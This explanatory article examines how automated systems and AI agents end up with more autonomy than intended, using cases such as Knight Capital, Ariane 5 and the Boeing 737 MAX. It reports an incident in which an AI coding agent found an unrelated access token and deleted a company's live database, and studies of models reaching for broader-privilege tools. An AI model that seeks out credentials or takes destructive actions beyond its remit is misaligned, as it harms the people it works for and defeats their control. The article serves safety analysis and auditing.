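# Unintended autonomy in learning systems and how to audit it

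## What counts as giving a system more autonomy than intended?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues its objectives without a person controlling each step. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) reports that autonomous systems in use for decades, such as London's Docklands Light Railway, have good safety records. Newer ones include self-driving cars, factory robots that share a floor with people, and AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks through tools such as a browser or a code shell. Excess autonomy is freedom a system has that the people responsible for it never meant to give it.

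A designer should be able to say what any such system can do, and what it can change about itself, without asking anyone. *Action freedom* is the set of actions a system can take in a given situation without a person's approval. *Learning freedom* is what a system may change about itself, which data it may learn from, which signal it may optimize for, and when. A spam filter that retrains every night on the messages its users flag has some learning freedom but very little action freedom, since it can only move mail into a folder. An aircraft autopilot with fixed rules has plenty of action freedom and no learning freedom.

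A system can react to its circumstances without learning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which responds to the temperature all day through a rule that may never change. A language model also gives different answers to different instructions while its parameters (the numbers that training sets) stay the same. But the software around the model may save notes that the model reads later, and under the definition above those notes are a learning freedom, even though no parameter changes. The OECD and EU AI Act definitions of an AI system, both quoted in *INSYTE*, a scheme for classifying AI systems (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), also list autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment as separate properties.

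### The four scopes

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle customers' emails. The managers want it to look up orders and to write and send replies. The safety assessment dates from an earlier plan, in which the agent drafted replies and a clerk sent them. The agent's login also allows refunds, because every login to the order system does. In six months the agent has never issued a refund.

| Scope | Meaning | In the shop |
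|---|---|---|
| Intended | The freedom that the responsible people meant to give | Look up orders, draft and send replies |
| Documented | The freedom that the specification, safety assessment or permit describes | Look up orders, draft replies |
| Granted | The freedom that the built and configured system in fact has | Look up orders, draft and send replies, issue refunds |
| Exercised | The part of the granted scope that the system has used so far | Look up orders, draft and send replies |

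Write $G(s)$ for the actions that the system can take without approval in situation $s$, and $I(s)$ for the actions that the responsible people meant it to be able to take there. The excess is

$$E(s) = G(s) \setminus I(s),$$

the granted actions minus the intended ones. In the shop it has one member, the refund. (For learning freedom the same subtraction works, with changes to the system in place of actions.)

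Sending replies is not excess autonomy, even though the assessment never mentions it, because the managers wanted the system to do it. Their paperwork is out of date, which is worth fixing but is a separate problem. It is worse when the documents permit something nobody intended. If someone had copied the login's full permissions into the assessment, the documents would match the system perfectly, but nobody would have meant to allow the refund. So comparing a system with its documents finds excess autonomy only to the extent that the documents record what people intended.

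The situation matters because an action such as overtaking can be fine on a dry motorway but not in snow. Amounts matter too. Control engineers use the word *authority* for how far a system can move a control surface or actuator. If the designers meant a system to move a tailplane slightly and it can move it a long way, there is an excess, even though "move the tailplane" appears on both lists. The formula covers this case if each size of movement is treated as a separate action. It doesn't measure how serious an excess is, though, and permission to issue a refund of any size can matter more than a hundred unintended permissions to read data.

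Working out $G(s)$ is hard because a model on its own has no logins or tools. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that auditors often need to assess the whole deployed system: model, controlling software, memory, tools, credentials and surroundings. An agent with a read-only login can't change a database directly, but it may still cause changes if people, or another program with wider permissions, act on its output. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) separate an agent's *agency*, its capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends partly on its tools, from its *autonomy*, the extent to which its designers let it run without its user. Their example of low agency with high autonomy is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. Action freedom includes both, so either an extra tool or a missing request for approval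 can give a system more of it than intended.

### Why an excess can stay hidden

Operating records show only the exercised scope. Suppose each conversation independently has a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing a complaint that would prompt a refund. The chance that 1,000 conversations include no such complaint is $(1 - 1/5000)^{1000}$, or about 82%. The shop should therefore expect to see no refunds in a record of that length, whether or not the agent can issue them. The rate can also change if a sale brings in different customers or somebody writes an email meant to provoke a refund. A system that learns to behave differently may also start using permissions it has always had.

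Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz (2021), in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, make a similar distinction in robotics. They treat autonomy as the set of algorithms that an agent can perform, and use "fulfillment" for how well the agent lives up to that potential. They use the gap between the two to measure performance, but the unused potential is also the place to look for excess autonomy.

### Malfunction, bad decisions and overtrust

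If the shop's agent tells a customer the wrong delivery date, it has malfunctioned within its intended scope, because the managers did want it to send replies. One way to distinguish a malfunction from excess autonomy is to imagine the fault repaired. Better delivery data would correct the date but leave the agent's refund permission unchanged. McDermid and colleagues describe a car industry standard that covers part of this problem. The standard, on "safety of the intended functionality", concerns whether a system is safe when it behaves normally and nothing has broken. Excess autonomy can also exist when nothing has broken, though a fault may reveal it, as when a faulty sensor reading leads a system to use a power that nobody meant it to have.

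A freedom that somebody granted on purpose isn't excess either, even if it turns out badly. If the managers had decided to let the agent refund up to £500 and then lost money on it, $G(s)$ and $I(s)$ would be the same set, and the decision itself would need reconsidering. After a loss, people have reasons to remember that they never meant to allow it, so evidence of what they intended is most useful when it dates from before the loss.

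Users can trust a system too much or too little without any change in the autonomy it was granted. Porter and colleagues cite research showing that the name "Autopilot" unjustifiably raises people's perception of a car's safety when the driver must still supervise it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over, while others hesitated to give an AI agent an instruction because they couldn't tell how far it would go. The distinction is less clear when the design requires a person to approve each action and that person approves everything unread. The system's freedom to act is unchanged on paper, but the approval step no longer restrains it.

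### Levels, operating conditions and human roles

Engineers usually describe a system's freedom as a level. Porter and colleagues trace the habit to a 1950s taxonomy of factory automation and to work on undersea robots in the late 1970s. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's undersea scale has ten steps, and at the tenth the computer decides everything and ignores the human. For cars, the usual scale is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which runs from 0 to 5. From Level 3 upwards, a feature performs the whole driving task while it is on. The levels apply to individual features, so one car can have a Level 2 motorway assistant and a Level 4 parking function.

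A level doesn't specify where or when a system is meant to operate. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, does this by setting out the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the designers mean a driving system to work. SAE's definition, as reproduced in ACT Research's *What is Operational Design Domain*, ties the domain to a particular system or feature. McDermid and colleagues use a broader term, "operational domain model", so that the idea also fits ships and robots. In the notation above, leaving the domain shrinks $I(s)$ but may not change $G(s)$. If fog is outside the domain, for example, the designers intend the car only to stop safely or return control to a person when fog appears, yet its motor and steering work as well as they did in sunshine. A human driver would notice the fog, but Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*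 that automation removes the closely attentive human who used to enforce operational limits. Without that person, a limit that exists only in a document does not restrict the granted scope.

Another way to describe a system is by what is left for the person to do. Feng and colleagues define five levels for AI agents by the user's role:

- An *operator* plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
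- A *collaborator* shares the planning and can take over any piece of the work.
- A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences but may have no means of taking control.
- An *approver* comes in only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- An *observer* can read the log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The examples of all five roles use the same model, tools and request, to show that the role is a choice and isn't determined by the model's capabilities. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) describes four arrangements for critical infrastructure: a person approves each action, supervises and steps in only in exceptional cases, sets high-level goals and limits, or takes no routine part. The last arrangement keeps predefined safety constraints and fallbacks, so a system with nobody in the loop can still be limited to a narrow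 range of actions.

All of these scales lose information when they rate a whole system with one number. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues proposed rating four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. For example, a hospital monitor might gather and interpret every reading but leave treatment to a nurse, while a drug pump might need a nurse to enter the readings but then change the dose itself. Averaging the four ratings would put both devices somewhere in the middle, even though only the pump can change a patient's treatment without anyone agreeing to it.

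Porter and colleagues describe further problems with autonomy levels. A Level 3 car has a human as its fallback, but a Level 3 ship on one maritime scale does not. Carmakers have started using "Level 2+" and "Level 2++". A maker can also draw attention away from whatever else makes a system hard to control by calling it "just" Level 1 or 2. Porter and colleagues' own scheme rates eight properties from 0 to 5, which allows $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, combinations. It scores freedom from human intervention separately from freedom from human monitoring. The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) add that levels suggest linear progress and can make switching tasks between people and machines look simpler and safer than it is.

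Levels are still useful for comparing products and planning development, which is roughly what people designed them for. They work poorly for finding excess autonomy, because the excess can be a single action. The shop's agent would get the same level with or without the refund permission. Feng and colleagues make a related point when they write that an agent able to earn money after one simple approval from its user would pose similar risks to an agent that needed no approval, although the two are at different levels.

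### Where the idea comes from

Safety engineers were using the phrase "accidental autonomy" before AI agents were common. Faulkner and Nicholson (2020), in *The Emergence of Accidental Autonomy*, applied it to "systems without human oversight that implement safety-related functionality or services" when nobody had intended to build one. They say it builds up from small changes that affect safety only in combination, from the reuse of old products and processes, and from assumptions that a design or its context is complete. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose trim software played a part in two fatal crashes. John McDermid had used the phrase three months earlier in the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019), where he remarked that Boeing may never have thought of that software as autonomous.

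Excess autonomy is a broader notion than Faulkner and Nicholson's term. It includes functions unrelated to safety, like the refund, and systems that a person oversees but that have more authority than anyone intended. It also doesn't depend on the cause. Faulkner and Nicholson's term requires changes that accumulated over time, whereas a single careless setting is enough to put an action into $E(s)$.

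In later work on AI agents, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much autonomy people grant a system from how reliably the system uses it. A system with broad permissions may do badly on long tasks, while a very capable one may work under close supervision. An agent can therefore have much more autonomy than intended even if it has never made a mistake, and frequent mistakes don't mean that it has any excess. The amount of reliability required does depend on autonomy, however. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends that the requirement rise with the agent's autonomy, and observes that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because they augment a human's work. An unnoticed excess of autonomy therefore undermines the reliability evidence too, because the requirement was set for a system with less freedom than the real one has.

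### When the intention is unclear

The formula needs an $I(s)$, and sometimes there isn't a definite one.

What people intend a system to do is often vague. McDermid and colleagues treat this as part of what autonomy is, since autonomous systems pursue objectives that people can define only partially or implicitly. Someone who asks a human to drive from York to London leaves out nearly all the details, and the driver fills them in. When a machine drives, it makes those decisions instead. Probably nobody considered whether the car should mount a kerb to let an ambulance through. Porter and colleagues give reasons other than carelessness for leaving specifications open: it saves time and money, several routes lead to the same objective, or people can't state exactly what they want. If every unlisted action counted as excess autonomy, so would most of what a learning system does.

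Intentions can also be divided. As McDermid wrote in 2019, organisations develop, operate and regulate these systems, not individuals. If the shop's sales team wanted the agent to give refunds and its finance team assumed it couldn't, then "what the shop intended" has no single meaning. Sometimes nobody formed an intention. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Levels of Autonomy* estimates that most organisations using AI agents have no formal classification of autonomy and decide it ad hoc. This is one author's estimate, based on conversations with practitioners and various industry surveys, so it is stronger evidence that the practice is common than that a majority of organisations follow it.

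When the responsible parties disagree about what they intended, the amount of excess autonomy is a range. The low end counts only the granted actions that all of them had ruled out, and the high end counts every granted action that at least one of them never agreed to. If sales wanted the shop's agent to issue the refund and finance did not, the refund counts at the high end but not the low end. Someone with the authority to decide for the whole shop has to settle whether it was excess, because examining the agent more closely won't.

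## How can design decisions widen what a system may do without anyone deciding it?

Excess autonomy often enters a design through a sensible decision made for another purpose. For example, a shop might give its email agent a login that also lets it issue refunds, without anyone deciding that it should be able to. This happens in at least seven common ways, and a single accident can involve several of them.

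### What the specification leaves out

For many systems, nobody can write a complete specification of what the system should do. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call the difference between the intended and the specified behaviour the *semantic gap*. They trace it to three causes: the system's surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe in full, the system itself is complex and may change as it runs, and it takes over decisions that used to depend on human interpretation and judgement. For example, a rule against crossing the solid line in the middle of a road seems easy to write, but a vehicle may need to cross the line when something blocks its lane.

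A gap in the specification turns into excess autonomy when whoever builds the system fills it with a permission. Suppose a council orders a robot mower for a park. The specification gives the boundary of the lawn, the mowing hours and the height of the grass, but doesn't mention the wildflowers that come up along one edge in May. The programmer has to write some rule for plants taller than the grass, and lets the mower cut them because otherwise it would stop at every overgrown patch. The mower can now cut the wildflowers, though the council never meant it to. A reviewer who checks the mower against the specification will find that it complies, because the specification has no rule about wildflowers.

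Designers can narrow the gap by limiting the system's task. Burton and colleagues describe self-driving functions that work only on certain stretches of motorway and never overtake. Such limits make a system less useful and can open a gap somewhere else. Burton and colleagues' medical example is AI Clinician, which advises on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. It works from 48 variables in the patient's electronic record, which keeps the problem manageable. But the record leaves out much of what a doctor notices at the bedside, so the program may recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already.

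### Small steps with no limit on the total

If each action can change something by at most $a$, and the system may take $k$ actions, the real limit is

$$A = k \times a.$$

Suppose the controller for a small hotel pool may add up to 50 ml of acid per dose and one dose every ten minutes. Over an eight-hour night, that allows 48 doses, or 2.4 litres. On a normal night, the sensor registers the first dose or two and the controller stops, so nobody sees it add that much. If the sensor sticks, the controller adds all 48 doses. The 2.4-litre total isn't written anywhere, so a reviewer finds only "50 ml" in the specification, agrees that this amount is harmless and moves on.

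A pricing program that may cut a price by 2% every hour can cut it by $1 - 0.98^{24}$, or about 38%, in a day, since each cut applies to the already reduced price. Repetition also mattered on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose trim software could move the tailplane again after each pause.

The trading firm Knight Capital used a router that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. Feldman's case brief describes a feature in the old code that counted the shares and stopped the router once it had filled the parent order. Knight lost this limit when it moved the feature, in 2005 according to Finance Magnates, and never retested it. Knight no longer intended to use that part of the router but left it in, according to Advisor.ca, and in July 2012 a technician failed to copy new code to one of the servers. On 1 August the router sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while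 trying to fill 212. It traded more than 397 million shares, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

That is roughly a hundred shares traded for every order sent, so a cap on the size of a single order would probably have done nothing. According to Mondaq, US rules already required brokers to have controls on their total exposure as well as on erroneous and duplicate orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2013), found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards, and the firm paid $12 million to settle. The router had malfunctioned, but repairing its counter would not have fixed the excess autonomy, which was the lack of adequate limits on what the router could send.

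### Permissions wider than the task

A dentist's booking program needs to check when the dentist is free. The calendar service offers developers a single permission, "manage calendar", so the program can also delete every appointment. Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem because excess permission, unlike missing permission, doesn't make the program fail any test of whether it can do its job.

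People sometimes grant a broad permission even though a narrower one exists. In April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing, when it found that the login details didn't match. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The token was originally meant for managing custom domains, according to Notebookcheck, but it could authorise any operation.

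Railway did offer tokens that covered only one workspace or project. But Abdelwahab concedes in Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that it wasn't obvious which kind to pick and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard also had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that sent the same request through the API (the interface for other software) deleted it at once. Anyone who had reviewed only the dashboard would have concluded that deletions were reversible. Railway recovered the data and announced the same 48-hour delay for the API in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

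The agent's granted scope therefore included a token that apparently nobody had meant to give it. A list of the credentials PocketOS had assigned to the agent wouldn't have been enough to work out $G(s)$, because the agent could also use any other credential it could find on the machine.

### Parts moved to a new setting

Suppose a company sells warehouses a delivery robot whose software includes a routine for nudging light obstacles, mostly empty boxes, out of the way. The company then sells the robot to a hospital, where a light obstacle may be a drip stand attached to a patient. The robot can do exactly what it could before, so $G(s)$ hasn't grown, but $I(s)$ has shrunk because nobody at the hospital wants it to push things.

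A good record in the old setting makes this easy to miss. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) reports that the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movement, came from Ariane 4. Furniss writes in FlightGlobal that the unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches but nobody had tested it on the new rocket's flight path. One of its functions aligned the system before lift-off and kept running during the ascent, as it did on Ariane 4. Because Ariane 5 accelerated faster, the function failed, and both the main unit and its backup shut down.

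Ariane 5 didn't need that function in flight. Koopman, Kane and Black note in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019) that engineers left it in place to avoid requalifying the component. This is understandable, because removing code from a part with a good record means testing the part again. But it gives reviewers an incentive to keep abilities no one needs. The inquiry's first recommendation, reproduced in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, was that no software function should run during flight unless it is needed.

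Faulkner and Nicholson note that approval of a system built from reused parts depends on how well the assessor knows those parts in their setting, and that an assessor who knows the old setting well may not question the new one. Developers of self-driving vehicles also buy components designed in other industries, such as mine safety, and Koopman and colleagues warn that a familiar brand name doesn't make such a component safe in a car.

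### When a person stops checking

A pharmacy's stock program proposes an order every evening, and the pharmacist deletes anything odd before pressing "send". After three years without a bad order, the manager lets the program send its orders automatically. The manager meant to let it send only orders like those in the record of sent orders. But it can now also order the odd items that the pharmacist used to delete, which don't appear in that record.

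Koopman and colleagues call this the *human filter* pitfall. The arithmetic is simple. Let $f$ be the rate at which the machine does something dangerous, and $m$ the share of those cases that the person fails to catch. The rate of failures that anybody sees is then

$$f \times m.$$

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Latronico, 2019) explains that part of the total failure rate in supervised road tests of self-driving cars is the rate at which the system fails multiplied by the fraction of failures the supervisor misses. If the pharmacy's program proposes a dangerous order once in 1,000 evenings and the pharmacist misses one in 100 of these, a bad order goes out once in 100,000 evenings. Without the pharmacist, it goes out once in 1,000. Removing the pharmacist multiplies the rate by $1/m$, where $m$ is the fraction of dangerous orders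 the pharmacist misses, so the record from supervised use is more misleading the more careful the pharmacist was.

Logging everything the person rejected would help only if the filtering consists of rejections. Koopman and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an automatic emergency brake that works badly when an obstacle appears in a tight curve. Human drivers slow down for tight curves out of habit, so the brake is rarely needed there and its record looks good. A driverless car that took the same curves as fast as its tyres allowed would depend on the brake in the situation where it is weak. The human drivers never overrode anything, and most wouldn't have known that slowing down kept the brake out of situations it handled badly.

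### Fallbacks that start in the wrong emergency

Designers usually give emergency behaviour a lot of authority, because an emergency leaves no time to ask. Suppose a greenhouse controller opens every vent when it loses its temperature reading. Its designers were worried that the sensor would fail on a summer afternoon and the plants would overheat. Instead, the sensor fails on a January night, and the frost kills the plants. The designers had treated "no reading" as meaning "may be overheating". Their test missed the problem because it only checked that the vents opened when the sensor was unplugged.

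The navigation units on Ariane 5 were designed to shut down when they detected a fault. This is reasonable if one unit has broken and a healthy one can take over. It was the wrong response to flight conditions that affected both units at the same time, and it left the rocket without guidance. The inquiry recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data, which in effect removes a unit's ability to shut itself down.

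Choosing a fallback gets harder as a system relies less on people. Burton and colleagues observe that a car without a backup driver needs a specification for every situation, including ones where it can't reach a completely safe state. Stopping at the side of the road is a good fallback on most roads, but some have nowhere to pull over.

### Small changes that nobody adds up

A lender's software approves loans of up to £1,000 without a clerk. In March the lender raises the limit to £1,500. In June it drops the income check for existing customers, who have a good repayment record. In September the marketing department asks for a broader definition of "existing customer" so it can send its newsletter to anyone with an account, and a programmer changes the definition in the shared customer database. Someone who opened an account this morning can now borrow £1,500 with no income check. Each reviewer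 compared the new version with the previous one and found a minor difference.

Reviewing every combination of changes isn't practical. Ten changes can combine in $2^{10} - 10 - 1 = 1{,}013$ groups of two or more. Most of these groups are harmless because their changes don't interact, but finding the ones that do is a large part of the review. Koopman and colleagues argue that no software change can safely be called "small" without rigorous analysis, because one wrong line can cause a catastrophe. They criticise a 2016 US policy on automated vehicles that asked for a new safety assessment only after significant changes. Reviewers can't tell whether a change is significant by counting the altered lines, especially when the modules depend heavily on each other. Knight's two changes came seven years apart, and moving one block of code probably looked minor in 2005.

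### What learning from data makes worse

All of this can happen in a system that doesn't learn. People wrote the code that ran in the Ariane unit and Knight's router, and the arithmetic for repeated steps is the same whether a programmer or a training process produced the steps. Learning matters most where a design leaves behavior unspecified, because a learned model will still do something there that nobody chose.

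Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves the problem of the semantic gap. Developers can supply examples instead of rules, but they then have to show that the learned behaviour matches what they intended. That is hard when a model may give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in a nearly identical one.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how language models fill gaps in their written instructions. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and left some of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met the missing requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only under some condition, like warning about bad weather, the figure was 22.9%. Listing every requirement didn't solve the problem, because accuracy could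 fall by 19% as the list grew. Most of the requirements concerned the content and style of text, so the percentages don't measure how often a model ends up with too much freedom to act.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, come closer to that question. They gave seven models access to tools in areas such as banking and healthcare, and wrote each of 240 requests in a precise, a moderate and a vague wording that all needed the same minimal set of tools. With precise wording the models called almost nothing extra. With vague wording they called about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models behave as if leaving out a needed tool were worse than calling an unneeded one. If the first mistake costs $r$ times as much as the second, the best policy is to call any tool whose chance of being needed is above

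$$\tau = \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

With $r = 9$, a 10% chance is enough. More tools meet that threshold when a request is vague. They offer this as an interpretation that fits the data and don't claim to have found the mechanism inside the models.

The experiment counts a tool as unnecessary if the literal wording of the request doesn't require it. Someone who asks a banking agent a vague question about their finances might be glad to see their savings as well as their current account, so the figure of 2.7 overstates how far the models went beyond what users wanted. Still, human raters judged most of the extra calls unwanted or neutral. A designer who words a request loosely can therefore have much the same effect as one who grants extra permissions, provided the agent has the tools available.

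Learned behaviour can also include fallbacks that no programmer wrote. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in 544 scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broader ones, all sufficient for the task. Six models used a broader tool in more than 30% of scenarios, and three did so in fewer than 10%. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary faults, such as connection errors, which broader access can't fix. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to a broader tool in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. The PocketOS agent also went looking for a token after its login details failed, though one incident can't show that the cause was the same.

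*FORTIS* (2026), a test of over-privilege in ordinary use, describes other reasons models choose broader tools. Some models choose whichever tool needs fewer inputs. Others, when asked about several items, use a tool that covers all of them instead of using a narrow tool several times. A coarse permission is more likely to matter when it is given to such a model than to a fixed script that calls only one function. The large differences between models suggest that developers can train away at least some of this behavior, but training doesn't remove the permissions a model has been given.

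Small changes also become harder to track because a supplier can update a model while the developer using it changes nothing. Yang, Shi and colleagues compared successive versions of two model families. When a requirement was missing from the prompt, performance on it fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, nearly twice the rate for requirements that the prompt included. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. That change wouldn't prompt a safety review, but an update could also remove cautious behavior that a developer relied on without specifying it in the prompt.

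### Is this only ordinary engineering error?

Engineers already have names for all of these mistakes, such as "incomplete requirements" and "bad access control", and an experienced engineer might ask what "excess autonomy" adds. IDSA, an industry group concerned with digital identity, made a similar argument after the PocketOS deletion, saying that the model was incidental because an intern with too much access, or a tired developer at two in the morning, could have done the same damage with the same token. Badly specified goals are not unique to machines either. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, mention a dolphin that earned fish for bringing litter to its handler and learned to hide the litter and tear off small pieces to earn more. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) treats accidents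 as inevitable in any system whose parts are complex and tightly linked, however careful its designers were.

The objection is mostly right about causes. The mistakes are ordinary, and people made most of them long before AI agents existed. IDSA goes a little too far in calling the model incidental, given how much models differ in their choice of tools. The case for the concept rests on what it leads a reviewer to look for. After the Knight Capital losses, an SEC official advised brokers to ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned. That question would have helped Knight, but it would have been less useful at Railway, where the token was valid and the API carried out the request as it would have for any other program. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) makes the general point about road vehicles that traditional safety analysis, which traces the effects of component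 faults, can miss failures that come from how components interact with each other and their surroundings.

A reviewer looking for excess autonomy asks what the system could do while everything works, and whether anyone meant it to have that ability. The question is familiar for tokens and logins, because security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. The concept of excess autonomy is more useful where people don't think in terms of permissions at all, as with the running total of acid in the pool or the orders the pharmacist used to delete.

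The question is also harder to answer than the one about faults. An engineer can list the components of a greenhouse controller and consider how each could fail, but nobody can list everything an agent with a code shell could do. A reviewer therefore has to start with the worst outcomes and work back to the permissions that make them possible.

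## How did an aircraft's trim system get more authority than its safety assessment covered?

In 2016, during test flights of the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers gave the plane's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) about four times its original authority over the tail. Boeing did not redo the safety assessment. MCAS is a flight control function that follows fixed rules and does not learn, so only its action freedom is at issue.

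Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) contains its recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that had certified the aircraft.

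### Why the aircraft had MCAS

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an airliner's tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose mainly with a column that moves the elevator, a hinged panel along the stabilizer's rear edge. Holding the column takes effort, so an electric motor can tilt the whole stabilizer until the aircraft flies steadily with no force on the column. Pilots call this trimming. The stabilizer is much bigger than the elevator, and if it tilts far enough, pulling the column all the way back won't raise the nose.

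Boeing wanted more efficient engines on the 737 to compete with Airbus. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the engines were too big for the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. The NTSB explains that the new engine and its casing pushed the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was already high. (If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift.) In a tight high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled, but the rules require a smooth force. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. When that didn't solve the problem, it added MCAS to tilt the stabilizer and push the nose down.

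### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In the original design, MCAS could act only at high speed, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force were above set values. Each activation could tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, senior managers approved a version of MCAS that also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

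The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reports in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that MCAS took its values from a table and that Boeing added low-speed entries to the high-speed ones. SCSC (2021), the newsletter of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, also ties the 0.6 degrees to high speeds. The House committee's account is less exact and reads as if 2.5 degrees replaced 0.6. The accounts are consistent if 0.6 was the limit at high speed and 2.5 was the most that the new low-speed entries allowed.

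The change in activation conditions probably mattered as much as the change in size. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes an extension of MCAS to "the low-speed and 1g environment", where 1g is the G-force of ordinary level flight. Originally, MCAS also required a high G-force, so a false angle-of-attack reading couldn't activate it alone. After the extension, one faulty sensor could activate it if the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

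Boeing had already used MCAS on a military tanker built from its 767. That version could move the stabilizer only once per activation, had limited power to lower the nose, and used at least two sensors. Pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the column. The 737 MAX version had none of these limits. Boeing's engineers nevertheless didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because the tanker had it.

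### What repetition added

As the FAA (2020) explains in its review of the redesigned aircraft, MCAS reset itself whenever a pilot used the electric trim switch, however briefly, and let go. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS commanded another increment, of the same size wherever the stabilizer happened to be. Suppose each activation moves the stabilizer nose-down by $a$ degrees and the pilot trims back $r$ degrees before the next one. After $n$ activations the stabilizer is

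$$na - (n-1)r$$

degrees from where it started. With the flaps up, the pilot's switch moves the stabilizer at 0.2 degrees per second, so three seconds of trimming gives $r = 0.6$. With $a = 2.5$, three activations then add up to 6.3 degrees. Undoing one full activation takes 12.5 seconds on the switch, while MCAS, which moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, needs only about 9.3 seconds to make it.

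Boeing had considered repeated false activations and concluded that they were no worse than one. Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), a blog post on the certification, explains that Boeing expected pilots to return the aircraft to trim each time, so each activation would start afresh. On that assumption, $r = a$ in the formula, and the total never exceeds $a$. The safety case for repetition therefore depended on pilots trimming fully after every activation, and the software did nothing to ensure that they had.

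The only other limit on the total was mechanical. Boeing's *Stabilizer Trim System* (2022), a safety analysis that the FAA released under freedom of information law, lists a rule requiring physical stops on the stabilizer. But those stops have to leave room for all the trimming an airliner needs, and pilots can lose control before the stabilizer reaches a stop. According to the FAA, repeated commands tilted the stabilizer further than the crew could counter with the elevator alone. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. Twenty full activations would add up to 50 degrees of stabilizer movement, so the crew must have been trimming most of it back until near the end.

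### What the safety assessment left out

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing analysed failures using Revision C of the software requirements, which had only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

Boeing's reason was that high speed was the critical case. Physics gives this some support, because the force on a tilted surface grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so 2.5 degrees of tilt at half the speed produces about as much force as 0.6 degrees at full speed. The comparison no longer holds once the nose drops, because the aircraft speeds up with its stabilizer still tilted.

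The sensor analysis had a different gap. Boeing studied the worst combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. It had already rated this as catastrophic before MCAS existed, so adding MCAS couldn't worsen the rating, and Boeing left the analysis alone. But a single false reading is much more likely than the combination, and MCAS had changed the effects such a reading could have. The rules for modified aircraft didn't help, because they focus on what has changed and what the change affects. The sensors hadn't changed and MCAS didn't affect them, although their readings affected MCAS.

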